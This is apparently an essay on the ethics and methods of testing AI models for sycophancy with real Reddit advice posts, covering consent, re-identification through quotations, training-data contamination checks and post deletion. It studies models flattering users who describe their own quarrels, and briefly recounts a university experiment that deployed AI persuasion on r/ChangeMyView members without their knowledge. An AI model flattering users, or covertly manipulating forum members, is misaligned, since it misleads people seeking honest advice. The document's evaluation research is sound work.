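OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test used only downloaded posts, so it deceived nobody on the forum. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators are "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first, but will not accept the manipulation of members.

However, part of the Zurich study was offline work on old posts. The researchers fed 100 of a poster's comments into a model to guess the person's ethnicity, which required no contact with the poster. They also trained a model on other members' winning comments, then used it to argue with the forum. A tester who works only with old posts could make the same guesses or train the same kind of model, so working offline doesn't by itself make a test harmless.

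### Whether the benefit justifies not asking

A safety test may protect people who will ask a chatbot for advice at a bad moment. If models often tell users that they were right to sell their sister's piano, someone should find out, and tests that use invented quarrels may miss it. This is the best reason to use real posts without asking the people who wrote them, and it is a stronger reason for testing than for most training.

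But the Zurich researchers also appealed to the importance of their topic. That argument is persuasive only if the test works and somebody acts on the result. The details missing from *ELEPHANT*'s retold stories are therefore an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because a test that measures the wrong thing uses people's stories for little benefit. The argument is also weaker for a laboratory that keeps both its test and its scores secret than for a university that publishes its findings, because the public can't tell whether anyone benefited from the laboratory's work.

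The benefit also justifies only what the test needs, which seldom includes the username or a printed copy of the post.

### Whether testing is gentler than training

Using posts in a test avoids one reason many people object to training, which is that a company builds a product from their words and sells it, perhaps in competition with the forum they wrote for.

The Twitter survey suggests that people also care about other things, and testing does worse than training on several of them. About 21% of respondents were uncomfortable with a study that analysed their tweet along with millions of others, but 47% were uncomfortable if it was one of only a few dozen. Some 17% disliked analysis by a program alone, compared with 37% if researchers read the tweet. Training usually resembles the first case in each comparison. A test set of 2,000 posts falls between the two sizes, and people may well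 read its items to check the grading.

Quotation also affected how comfortable people were. About 26% were uncomfortable with being quoted anonymously in a paper, and 56% with being quoted with their username.

Using posts in a private test that only a small team can read is probably easier on the people who wrote them than training a commercial model on the same posts. But a published test set that reproduces each post in full, with a verdict attached, is probably harder on the people in it than training would be, even if no company earns anything from it. How large the test is, who can read it and whether it is published matter more here than whether the tester calls the work testing or training.

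### How a quotation leads back to an account

Removing the username from a quotation does little to hide who wrote it, because the wording itself is close to unique. A rough estimate of how many times a phrase would turn up by chance elsewhere on a site is

E = M × 2^(−bn)

Here M is the number of places where the phrase could start, n is its length in words, and b is the average information in each word, in bits. Suppose a site holds about a trillion words (2⁴⁰) and each word carries about 5 bits, narrowing the possibilities by a factor of 32. A 12-word quotation then has 2^(40 − 60) expected chance matches, or about one in a million, and an eight-word quotation has about one. Stock phrases such as "I don't know what to do any more" are an exception because thousands of people have written them, while few have written about selling a sister's piano six years after her divorce.

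A reader who sees that sentence in a paper can search for its exact wording online. If the thread is still indexed, the search will turn up the man's username, which leads to his other posts, perhaps including questions about his job and his town. The Zurich researchers' profiling model shows that software can infer personal details from such posts. If search engines no longer list the thread, the reader can try archives of Reddit posts. A journalist once searched for a tweet quoted in a research paper and contacted the person who wrote it, who had not known about the study.

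Some researchers now paraphrase every example. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) does this and also leaves out usernames, links and subreddit names. It recognises that people can expect some privacy for public posts. But paraphrasing in a paper achieves little if the accompanying dataset contains the original wording. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* paraphrases its quotations but comes with a corpus that replaces each username with a hash, a code computed from the username, so all of a person's posts carry the same code. If the corpus includes the posts' wording, a reader who traces one post to an account can link that person's other posts in the corpus to the same account.

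### People other than the author

The commenter who wrote "YTA" meant to advise one man, not to set a standard for models. A tester who needs only the verdict can store "YTA" and leave out the rest of the comment. If she needs the wording, as Cheng and colleagues did, she owes the commenter the same care she owes the post's author. Credit won't usually make up for the lack of consent. In the Twitter survey, 58% of respondents didn't want attribution if a paper quoted them, and only 18% wanted it.

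The sister may be the easiest person to hurt, because acquaintances who recognise the piano will learn about her divorce, and her brother can't consent for her. A tester can remove details that don't affect the verdict, such as the town and the price, but rewriting the post changes what the test measures.

Minors are harder to protect than adults, partly because asking for consent can be intrusive. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares how parents and teenagers on Reddit describe young people's use of AI companions. The researchers decided against seeking consent because they would have had to contact many minors about sensitive disclosures. They release the posts' ID numbers but not the text or their labels, since a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. This is a sensible compromise, though anyone can still use an ID to find a post that remains online.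 A tester who doesn't need posts by minors can drop every post whose writer gives an age under 18, but some minors won't mention their age.

Testers should be similarly careful with posts by people in crisis. Someone who wrote about suicide or a violent partner may be alarmed by a stranger's message about it two years later, and the partner may recognise a published quotation. But safety testers need to know how models respond to these situations. If real posts are necessary, testers should keep them under controlled access and never publish them. Often they can pay clinicians or experienced helpline workers to write realistic cases instead.

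### Whether asking is impracticable

Having too many authors to contact is a weaker excuse for a tester with 2,000 posts than for a company that trains on billions of texts. It is weaker still for the ten posts that the tester prints in a paper, because the tester could contact those authors in an afternoon.

Asking everyone is still expensive. To end up with N consenting authors, a tester has to contact about

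N / (a × r × c)

where a is the share of accounts that still work, r is the share of those authors who reply, and c is the share of replies that agree. If these are 60%, 20% and 80%, she needs almost 21,000 messages to get 2,000 posts. Reddit may well treat that many messages as spam.

Refusals can also distort the test if people who wrote embarrassing posts refuse more often than others. Suppose a model flatters the author when responding to 80% of embarrassing posts and 40% of ordinary ones. If the forum has equal numbers of each, the true rate is 60%. But if only 10% of the people who wrote embarrassing posts agree to their use, compared with 30% of the others, embarrassing posts will make up only a quarter of the test. The measured rate then falls to 50%, making the model look safer than it is.

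These are good reasons not to require individual consent for every offline test, but a tester should still tell the forum what she is doing and use a method that needs no consent from strangers.

### Comparing the options

| | Cost | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | High: thousands of messages | Strong for authors, none for people they describe | Skews the sample; may distress some authors |
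| Public notice with removal | Low | Weak, except for people who see the notice | Silence is not consent |
| Consulting moderators | Low, but slow | Good for the forum's norms, indirect for individuals | Moderators can't consent for members |
| Commissioned posts | High per post | Strong for writers, who know the purpose | Less natural; no forum verdict |
| Synthetic posts | Low per post | Strong, if no real post is the model for them | May miss how people really write and quarrel |

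Public notice is better than secrecy, but removal on request puts most of the work on the people who wrote the posts. Hong and colleagues point out that people must first learn that a dataset includes them, then find their own entries and ask for their removal. A public search tool would help, but strangers could use it to look people up. A tester can avoid that risk by accepting requests sent from the Reddit account used to write the post, so the author doesn't have to reveal a real name.

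Moderators know things a tester doesn't, such as which topics attract teenagers or which threads journalists have already gone through. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules based on individual consent may miss harms to a whole community, and that future guidelines may need to include consultation. Moderators may refuse, but a tester should still ask and be ready to accept the answer. The r/ChangeMyView moderators said they would have turned down the Zurich experiment, which was a reason not to run it there.

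Commissioning 2,000 posts at $15 each would cost $30,000, and collecting five verdicts on each post at $1 per verdict would add $10,000. A large laboratory can easily afford that, but many university teams can't. The tester should ask writers to change the details of any real relatives, to avoid repeating the sister's problem.

Synthetic posts are the cheapest option, but a family quarrel written by a model may be tidier than a real one. They work best for tests in which the author's voice matters little. If a model retells a real post, researchers still owe something to the person who lived the story.

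For a sycophancy test that needs real quarrels, a reasonable minimum is to consult the moderators, post a notice with an easy way to opt out, remove posts by minors and people in crisis, and keep the full text private. The tester should then write to the few authors whose posts she wants to print. If the man with the piano doesn't reply, she can print an invented story instead.

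## Finding out whether the model has already seen the posts

A tester who can justify using a set of posts still has to consider whether the model was trained on them. With an old Reddit thread, it is safest to assume so. It is harder to tell what the model retained and how much that changes the score.

### Why forum posts are a hard case

Someone who writes new test questions for a model decides when to publish them, so she can first add a *canary string* to every file. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it was trained on at least one copy. Filtering works only if developers run the search and nobody shares the questions without the code.

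A canary string can't keep the original forum posts out of training data. The man with the piano published his thread long before anyone put it in a test set, and only the tester's copy contains the string. A filter that removes every document with the string will miss the copies on Reddit, in the archives and in the feed that Reddit licenses to AI companies. Training data that includes the thread also includes the answer key, because the verdict appears a few lines below the story.

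Popular threads also spread to news articles and narrated videos, and researchers share collections of them. For example, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used 2,000 YTA posts from data other projects had already collected, then fetched each post's top comment from Reddit.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) proposed a subtler marker in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. A language model rewords each question, favouring words from a secret list that changes depending on the preceding words. A model that later trains on the reworded questions picks up a slight preference for the same words, which a statistical test can detect. Sander and colleagues tested this by training small models. When contamination had raised a model's score on school science questions by 5 points, the test gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning that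 a clean model would produce a signal at least that strong about once in a thousand tries.

The watermark has the same limitation as the canary string, because it marks the reworded copy and not the thread. Both are more useful for text that first appears in the test set. A marker in *ELEPHANT*'s retold stories, for example, could show whether a later model had trained on them.

Reddit gives every post an ID, which might work better than a canary string. If a tester publishes her list of IDs, a willing developer can remove the original threads from its training data, which is little burden when there are only 2,000 of them. But copies without the ID would remain, and a dishonest developer could use the list to find and train on exactly those posts.

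### Exposure to the post, its label and the forum's style

A model's training data may have included the story about the piano, and perhaps also its label, "YTA". It may have included neither, but enough other threads from r/AmITheAsshole for the model to reproduce their style and predict how the forum tends to answer. Only exposure to the post or its label counts as contamination, but exposure to the other threads can also distort a score.

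Seeing the story in training probably matters least, because the tester shows the model the whole story anyway. Seeing the label matters more. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of seeing answers with 2,048 newly written programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed which answer was right, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

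Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect. But Singh repeated each training record 32 times, while the verdict on a little-read thread may appear in training data only once or twice. The experiment therefore shows that leaked labels can change a score by several points, but it doesn't show that forum labels usually do.

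Leaked labels hide sycophancy on YTA posts, but familiarity with the forum's style may make a model look more sycophantic than it is. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found more than twice as many NTA verdicts as YTA verdicts in a collection of 684,360 comments from the forum. A model that has learned this ratio has some reason to guess NTA, and a test made up entirely of YTA posts counts every such guess as sycophancy.

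The style of the posts could also push the score back down. A model that recognises the format might answer as bluntly as the forum's commenters do, but still flatter people who describe the same quarrel in an ordinary chat. The tester would then have measured how the model responds to r/AmITheAsshole posts rather than how it treats ordinary users.

She therefore can't correct a score by assuming that contamination always shifts scores in the same direction. But a bad result on old posts is usually more convincing than a good one. If a model has probably read the forum's verdict that the man with the piano was wrong, but still tells him he did nothing wrong, memory is unlikely to explain its answer. If it tells him he was wrong, it might be repeating the verdict from memory.

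### Rewriting the posts

One remedy is to reword each post so that the model no longer recognises it. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell 22,451 r/AmITheAsshole posts as free-standing dilemmas, without the forum's language or structure. They then asked the same model three times whether each new version seemed to come from r/AmITheAsshole, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) for which none of the answers was yes.

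GPT-4o mini recognised nearly 93% of the rewritten posts, but this is poor evidence that it had memorised them. The posts dated from July to December 2024, which Russo and colleagues described as after the GPT cutoff at the time. If that is right, the model could not have memorised any of them. It more likely recognised a kind of story, in which someone describes a family quarrel and asks who was wrong. The question also named the forum, which may have made a yes answer more likely. A good control would have been to ask the same question about letters to newspaper advice columns.

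The filter therefore probably removed posts because they were typical. The 1,618 that remain are those least like what people usually bring to the forum, which makes them an odd choice for testing everyday advice. Russo and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to ten models from six families, and another model may have memorised a dilemma that GPT-4o mini has not.

Rewording also removes less of the effect of contamination than one might expect. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 ways of updating test questions, using ten models and five benchmarks (standard public test sets). They trained clean models on the original questions, then scored each method on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the questions are updated. Resistance is the share of updated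 questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the originals. The table gives some of their results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after mild contamination.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six changes combined, including added context and reworded choices | 0.686 | 0.901 |
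| New questions about the same concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Replacing words with synonyms added almost no resistance to contamination. Combining six changes added two points, but changed a clean model's result on nearly a third of the questions. Only new questions gave much protection, and they largely make it a different test. None of the methods that tried to preserve a question's meaning resisted contamination significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. Sun and colleagues also describe a rewrite that turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

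Moral disputes are probably harder to reword without changing the model's answer than exam questions are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 2,939 r/AmITheAsshole posts, then compared four other models' verdicts on the old and new versions. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, because the models' verdicts changed on 4–13% of posts when they were asked again about the same text. But 24.3% of verdicts changed when Gemini retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's language, which is close to what Russo and colleagues did.

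These changes apparently occurred because the models were responding to how the narrator told the story. Lost details don't easily explain them, since two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict, a much better result than Wang's audit found for the *ELEPHANT* retellings. It is also unlikely that rewriting kept the models from recognizing posts they had memorized, because the posts were too recent for the models to have seen many of them.

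Rewriting a post may make it harder for the model to recognise, but removing the poster's voice seriously weakens a sycophancy test. The man with the piano mentions the six years it spent in his garage because he wants readers to side with him, and a sycophantic model will do so. Without his voice, the post loses much of the pressure the model is supposed to resist. The main test should therefore use the original text, with rewritten posts as a second set to check whether the result depends on the wording.

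### Sampling after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a thread that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. Using threads this recent is the best protection available, and it doesn't require changing their text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from January to March 2025 for this reason. The four models they tested came out between September 2024 and April 2025, so their training data can have included few of these posts, if any.

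The same posts are much less useful for testing a model released in late 2026, because its developer has had more than a year to collect them. Whether a post is new depends on the model, so the tester has to check again for each new model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva planned to release the dilemmas together with their labels, which would make the problem worse by putting the stories and answers in one file.

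How long a batch of posts remains unseen depends mainly on how quickly developers collect new text. A company with a live feed from Reddit could have a thread within hours, so a tester should plan for a batch to last one generation of models. Suppose she collects 250 posts every three months and always tests on the latest 1,000. A model whose cutoff was six months ago can have seen about half of them, which leaves 500 that are certainly new to it. If she needs 1,000 new posts for each model, she has to collect twice as fast.

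Developers usually give one cutoff date for a model, but some of the data from later stages of training may be more recent. A chatbot that can search the web may find the thread during the test, so the tester has to turn search off. New posts can also contain old text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as an example of text outside a model's training data, but the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had learned well. On a forum, people repost old stories and sometimes invent new ones from familiar parts, and a growing number may use AI to write them.

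### Asking the model to continue the post

A more direct check is to see whether a model can recite a post. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage and compare its continuation with the next 50. A strict version requires an exact match, while a near-verbatim version allows a few differences.

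Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how much the strict version can show using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, so they could check which passages were in it. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles written after the model's cutoff. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones (the false-positive rate), so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been correct guesses at predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%, but the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages.

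A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model has seen a text, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that it hasn't. If forum posts matched at the same rate as these Wikipedia passages, a tester who checked 1,000 posts that were all in the training data would identify about seven of them.

She can do better if she has access to the probabilities the model gives to each token, because she can then score every post instead of waiting for a perfect recital. Cooper and colleagues compare each suspect passage with N similar passages that the model can't have seen. The p-value for the suspect passage is

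p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where k is the number of unseen passages that score at least as high. If only four of 999 fresh posts score as high as the piano thread, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The comparison is only as good as the match between the two groups, and a tester who checks many posts will get false alarms. If she tests 1,000 unseen posts at a threshold of 1%, she should expect about ten.

The check is weakest for the label, which matters most. Any model that knows the forum can produce a three-letter label like "YTA" without having seen the thread. The tester could ask for the rest of the top comment instead, but many comments are short and predictable. A model may also remember which side the forum took without remembering any of the wording.

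### Filtering the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test items, which outsiders usually can't do. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that compared data from the later stages of training with the questions in 30 benchmarks. A program picked out samples that shared wording or meaning with a question, and a language model then judged each pair. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. The removed samples matched 1,808 questions, or 6% of the total, in 22 of the benchmarks.

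NVIDIA also tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered copies of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of harmless samples. The judge performed well but still missed 12.5% of the altered copies from one benchmark and 20.9% from the other. It wrongly flagged only one harmless sample.

The larger problem for forum posts is that developers may check the wrong training data or not search for the relevant test. NVIDIA's figures cover post-training data, but most Reddit text enters during pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) focused on midtraining, a stage between the two, because research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The team searched only for benchmarks in its own collection of tests, and a processing error made the first version of its filter miss one of them. A developer that doesn't know about a sycophancy test won't remove the posts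 used in it, and can't do so if someone else keeps the test private.

Even a filter that removed every test post would leave the forum's style in the training data. NVIDIA's judge treats similar style as harmless, which is sensible for maths questions. If a developer removed the 2,000 threads in a test set but kept millions of others from r/AmITheAsshole, its model would still have learned a great deal about the forum without having seen the answers.

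### Statistical detection

*Membership inference* is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods rely on the fact that a model gives higher probabilities to the words in text it was trained on. Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above one from outside it, which is 50% for guessing.

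Early results overstated how well detection methods worked, because the unseen texts differed from the seen ones in other ways. For example, if every unseen text is newer, a method can tell the two groups apart by references to recent events. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier comparisons for matching seen and unseen texts poorly, and for not properly checking that the "unseen" texts were absent from the training data.

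*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by using the order in which Pythia, a family of open models, was trained on its data. It tests a model saved partway through training, comparing documents used before that point with documents used after it. Programs that looked only at the texts could not tell the two groups apart, which shows that the groups were well matched. Methods that used the model had limited success in telling them apart.

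Other tests have produced similar results. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), methods based on word probabilities perform near chance on properly matched texts, and one method that examines a model's internal activity reached an AUC of only 54.0% for texts that appeared once in training. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Zarzecki and colleagues in which contamination audits of 25 models were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Some failures came from mismatched texts and others from samples that were too small.

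More powerful methods involve training extra models for comparison, which few testers can afford. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that these methods can work on pre-trained language models, but that their success did not correlate with whether a model could recite the text. A recital check and a membership test may therefore give different results for the piano thread even if both are working correctly.

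A detector can also miss posts that the model has seen. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions, then tested them in English. All four improved, and one rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Min-K%++, a popular detector, did no better than chance at identifying the questions the models had trained on. A detector could likewise miss a forum thread that the model has seen only as a news article or a translation. Detection is also fragile for models that reason at length before they answer, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

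#### Testing a whole dataset at once

It is easier to ask whether a model knows a dataset than whether it knows one post. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a method called CoDeC. It measures how confidently a model predicts an item alone, then measures it again with another item from the same dataset placed in front. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra example usually helps. With a familiar one, it has little to teach and may disrupt what the model has memorised, so confidence often falls. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls:

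S = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δᵢ < 0]

Here Δᵢ is the change in confidence on item i, and the bracketed term is 1 if confidence fell and 0 otherwise. If another thread lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 posts, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning that the model may have seen the posts. Across 13 models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%.

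But CoDeC scores also depend on style. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, it scored as highly contaminated even on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. They say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. Nearly any model trained on a lot of Reddit text could therefore get a high score on r/AmITheAsshole posts, including posts from last week.

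A tester could make use of this weakness by running CoDeC on old posts and on posts from after the model's training cutoff. If both scores are high, the model has probably learned the forum's style. If only the old posts score high, it may have been trained on the posts themselves. Nobody seems to have tried this on r/AmITheAsshole. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

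*Excess Separability* suggests preparing for such comparisons by withholding a random part of the items when building a test. If the questions are newly written, any later difference between the published and withheld parts points to contamination. Forum posts in both parts were public from the start, so the comparison can't show whether the model saw the original threads, but it can still show whether the model trained on the published test set.

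### A gap of six points

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 old posts from r/AmITheAsshole and 1,000 from after its training cutoff. The model agrees with the community label on 72% of the old posts and 66% of the new ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

so the 95% interval is 6 points plus or minus about 4, or roughly 2 to 10. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

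A small amount of contamination could explain the gap. If the model's verdict would match the forum's on 66% of posts without memorization, and always matches when the model has memorized the forum's verdict, then memorizing about 18% of the old verdicts would raise agreement to 72% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.18 ≈ 0.72). A recital check might miss nearly all of the memorized verdicts.

But the forum may also have changed. Russo and colleagues found that models agree with people much more closely when the commenters agree with one another. Suppose this model matches the label on 90% of posts with near-unanimous verdicts and 50% of the rest, whether the posts are old or new. If 55% of the old posts but only 40% of the new ones had near-unanimous verdicts, the model would score 72% on the old posts and 66% on the new ones. The whole gap would appear even if the model had seen none of the posts.

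Many changes could have this effect. Moderators may have started removing the most obvious cases, or new members may judge differently. The share of YTA verdicts may have changed. If the tester collected the new posts while people were still voting, some of the top comments may not have stayed on top. Old and new posts differ in more than whether the model has seen them, and overlooking this made the early membership tests look more accurate than they were.

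She can remove some of these differences by matching the batches on topic, length, verdict and how much the commenters agreed. She could also give both batches to an older model whose cutoff came before all 2,000 posts. That model can't have memorised any of them, so a gap in its scores would have to come from differences between the batches. If it also scores 6 points lower on the new posts, contamination is probably not the cause.

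Suppose instead that the older model scores 65% on the old posts and 64% on the new ones. Then only 1 of the 6 points seems to come from changes in the forum, and the other 5 may come from contamination. But each gap has its own error, and if the errors are independent, the interval for those 5 points runs from about −1 to 11. The true interval is probably narrower, because both models answered the same posts and will often fail on the same ones. With 4,000 posts in each batch, the interval would be about 2 to 8 even if the errors were independent.

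Whatever the cause, she should report 66% as the main result, because people who ask this model for advice will mostly describe quarrels that were not in its training data. She should also report the 72%, with the dates of both batches and the model's cutoff. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends also recording what kind of contamination the tester looked for, what access she had to the model, and how often her method raises false alarms. Without those details, a later reader can't tell whether "no contamination found" means that the model was clean or that the check was too weak to detect contamination.

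## Handling deleted posts while keeping results repeatable

If the man with the piano deletes his thread, a tester has to choose between respecting his decision and keeping her test unchanged. One deletion barely changes a score, but an advice forum can have hundreds.

### How often people delete posts

The best figures for these forums come from *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023). In August 2022, Reagle checked the first 1,000 posts from March 2022 on each of three advice subreddits. Users had deleted 43% of their posts on r/AmITheAsshole, 47% on r/Advice and 54% on r/relationship_advice, compared with 20% on a group of technology subreddits. The rate was only slightly higher, at 46%, for r/AmITheAsshole posts from March 2018, which users had had four more years to delete.

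That suggests people delete early or not at all, and Reagle's other data support this. He followed 1,689 posts from a single day on r/AmITheAsshole for 100 days. Most deletions came within the first day or week, and by day 40 only a few posts a day were disappearing. After 90 days, Reddit itself began removing some posts, apparently because the users who wrote them had closed their accounts.

Moderators also remove posts, including some that users delete themselves. On r/AmITheAsshole, moderators removed 14% of posts in 2018 and 78% in 2022, so anyone who collects threads there now starts from the minority that moderators left up.

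Reagle also interviewed 30 people about why they had deleted posts. Ten feared exposure, often because anyone who clicked on their username could see the post on their profile. Nine had got their answer, four had changed their minds or calmed down, and four felt attacked or misunderstood. One person, bored at work, made up quarrels and deleted them so that his or her profile wouldn't show several contradictory lives. (A test set is better off without those.)

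Most of Reagle's interviewees didn't much mind copies surviving elsewhere, as long as nobody could connect the copies to them. Sixteen were unconcerned, four were mildly concerned and three were moderately concerned. These answers are limited evidence for AI testers, because only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most afraid of exposure were probably the least likely to answer a stranger's message about a deleted post. He also asked about archives, not AI tests.

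Which posts disappear matters even more for a test. In *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, Vargo, Hopp and Masullo (2024) examined 1.09 million posts from 100 of the most active subreddits. Posters had deleted 24% and moderators had removed 23%, and both groups were more likely to take down posts that attacked people's identities, such as their race or gender. A test of how models respond to hateful language would therefore lose some of its most relevant items first.

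### How fast lists of identifiers decay

Researchers often publish only the ID numbers of posts, so that anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from the platform and gets only what is still there. Most of the evidence on how many of the listed posts remain available over time comes from Twitter.

Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, tried to re-download 147 million tweets from 30 collections up to four years old. About 81% were still available, though some of the older collections had fallen below 70%. The mix of words had hardly changed, which Zubiaga considered encouraging for research on text. This is less reassuring for safety testing, because two sets of posts can have similar vocabulary and still differ in how many of them a model handles badly.

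Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, measured the decay more closely. About 6% of tweets disappeared within a day and 16% within a month. For tweets at least a month old, the share still available after t days was roughly

f(t) = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017t)

A tester can use this curve to estimate what share of her posts will become unavailable after she collects them. A set of month-old tweets would lose 1 − f(395)/f(30), or about 21%, over the following year, and a set of year-old tweets would lose about 15%. Reddit may well differ, and nearly half of the missing tweets were hidden rather than deleted, because their authors had made their accounts private. Still, a loss of 10% or more in a year would not be surprising.

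Reagle's figures for Reddit are now four years old. He relied on Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit posts, and wrote in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* that he could no longer extend his data without it.

### What Reddit requires

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* bars academic researchers from keeping copies "beyond what is strictly necessary for the immediate research project". They must also re-run their queries against the latest data export, so that their findings reflect any removals and deletions. Both rules are awkward for a test set, which, unlike a study that ends with a paper, is meant to outlast the project that produced it. A cautious tester would ask Reddit for written approval to keep using the posts.

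Reddit stated in a 2026 clarification of its site rules that apps may not display or store local copies of content that a user has deleted. Its definition of "app" includes ordinary programs, bots and AI agents.

Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that companies that license Reddit's data may not use deleted posts or comments. According to Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, Reddit says it notifies licensees of deletions "in real-time" and can cut off a partner that ignores them. Redact is a vendor with an interest in the subject, so its account is weak evidence of how well the process works.

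Deleted posts can be hard to identify. Reagle found that Reddit marks a post's status with several undocumented attributes and changes its practice without notice. On r/AmITheAsshole, an automatic moderator also copies each new post into a comment, without the author's username, so that the discussion still makes sense if the author deletes the original. The piano story could therefore remain on the page after the man deletes his post. A tester has to check the status of the post itself and shouldn't treat the surviving comment as permission to use the story.

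#### Deletion after training

Deleting a Reddit post seldom affects a model already trained on it. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* raises this objection to Reddit's promise about deleted posts, since companies will not rebuild their models every time somebody deletes one.

Regulators have occasionally made companies delete models built from users' data. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) describes a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made Ever, a photo app company, delete the models it had built from its users' photos, though this was a penalty for deceiving customers. Even retraining a model without the deleted data may not keep that data private, since the paper cites research in which details of the original data came to light after such retraining.

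A tester can easily remove a post, with or without a legal duty to erase it, but her scores then become harder to compare.

### A score that falls while the model stays the same

In a hypothetical test set of 4,000 posts, authors delete 10% within a year. A model fails on 60% of the deleted posts and 40% of the rest. This might happen if people tend to delete posts about the quarrels in which they behaved worst, and the model tends to flatter them in those cases.

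At the start, the model fails on 240 of the 400 posts that will disappear and 1,440 of the other 3,600. That is 1,680 failures in 4,000, or 42%. A year later, the same model fails on 1,440 of 3,600, or 40%. In general, the measured rate falls by

d × (f_d − f_s)

where d is the share of posts deleted, f_d is the failure rate on those posts and f_s is the rate on the survivors. Here that is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 percentage points. If the model had failed equally often on both groups, the deletions would not have changed its score, however many there were.

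The mistake becomes serious when somebody compares a new model's score with an old published one. Suppose the new model fails on 41% of the surviving posts and would have failed on 62% of the deleted ones.

| | All 4,000 posts | The 3,600 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 42% | 40% |
| New model | 43.1%, but nobody can now measure it | 41% |

The new model is worse than the old one on both groups of posts, but the developer sees overall figures of 42% for the old model and 41% for the new one, and announces a small improvement.

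### Keeping scores comparable

The easiest precaution is to wait. Reagle advises researchers to use only posts whose authors have had a chance to delete them, and his data suggest that waiting six weeks would catch most deletions. Voting will have settled by then too. But a tester who wants posts from after a model's training cutoff can't wait long, because the next model may have trained on them.

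After that, she needs numbered versions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a new version number whenever a data file changes, and a record of what changed. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) want anyone who cites a test to give the version beside its name. If a developer doesn't give a version, they would assume the developer used the one that was current when it tested the model.

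Posts are deleted every day, but publishing a new version of the test set every day would be useless. A researcher can erase a post's text as soon as she finds that it has been deleted, and publish a new version each quarter. Between versions, she reports which version she used and how many items are missing.

But publishing every version's list of IDs lets anyone compare two lists, see which posts are gone, and look for those posts in an archive. Replacing some other items at the same time would hide the deletions, but the record of changes could not then include the exact reason for each one.

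#### Re-scoring old models

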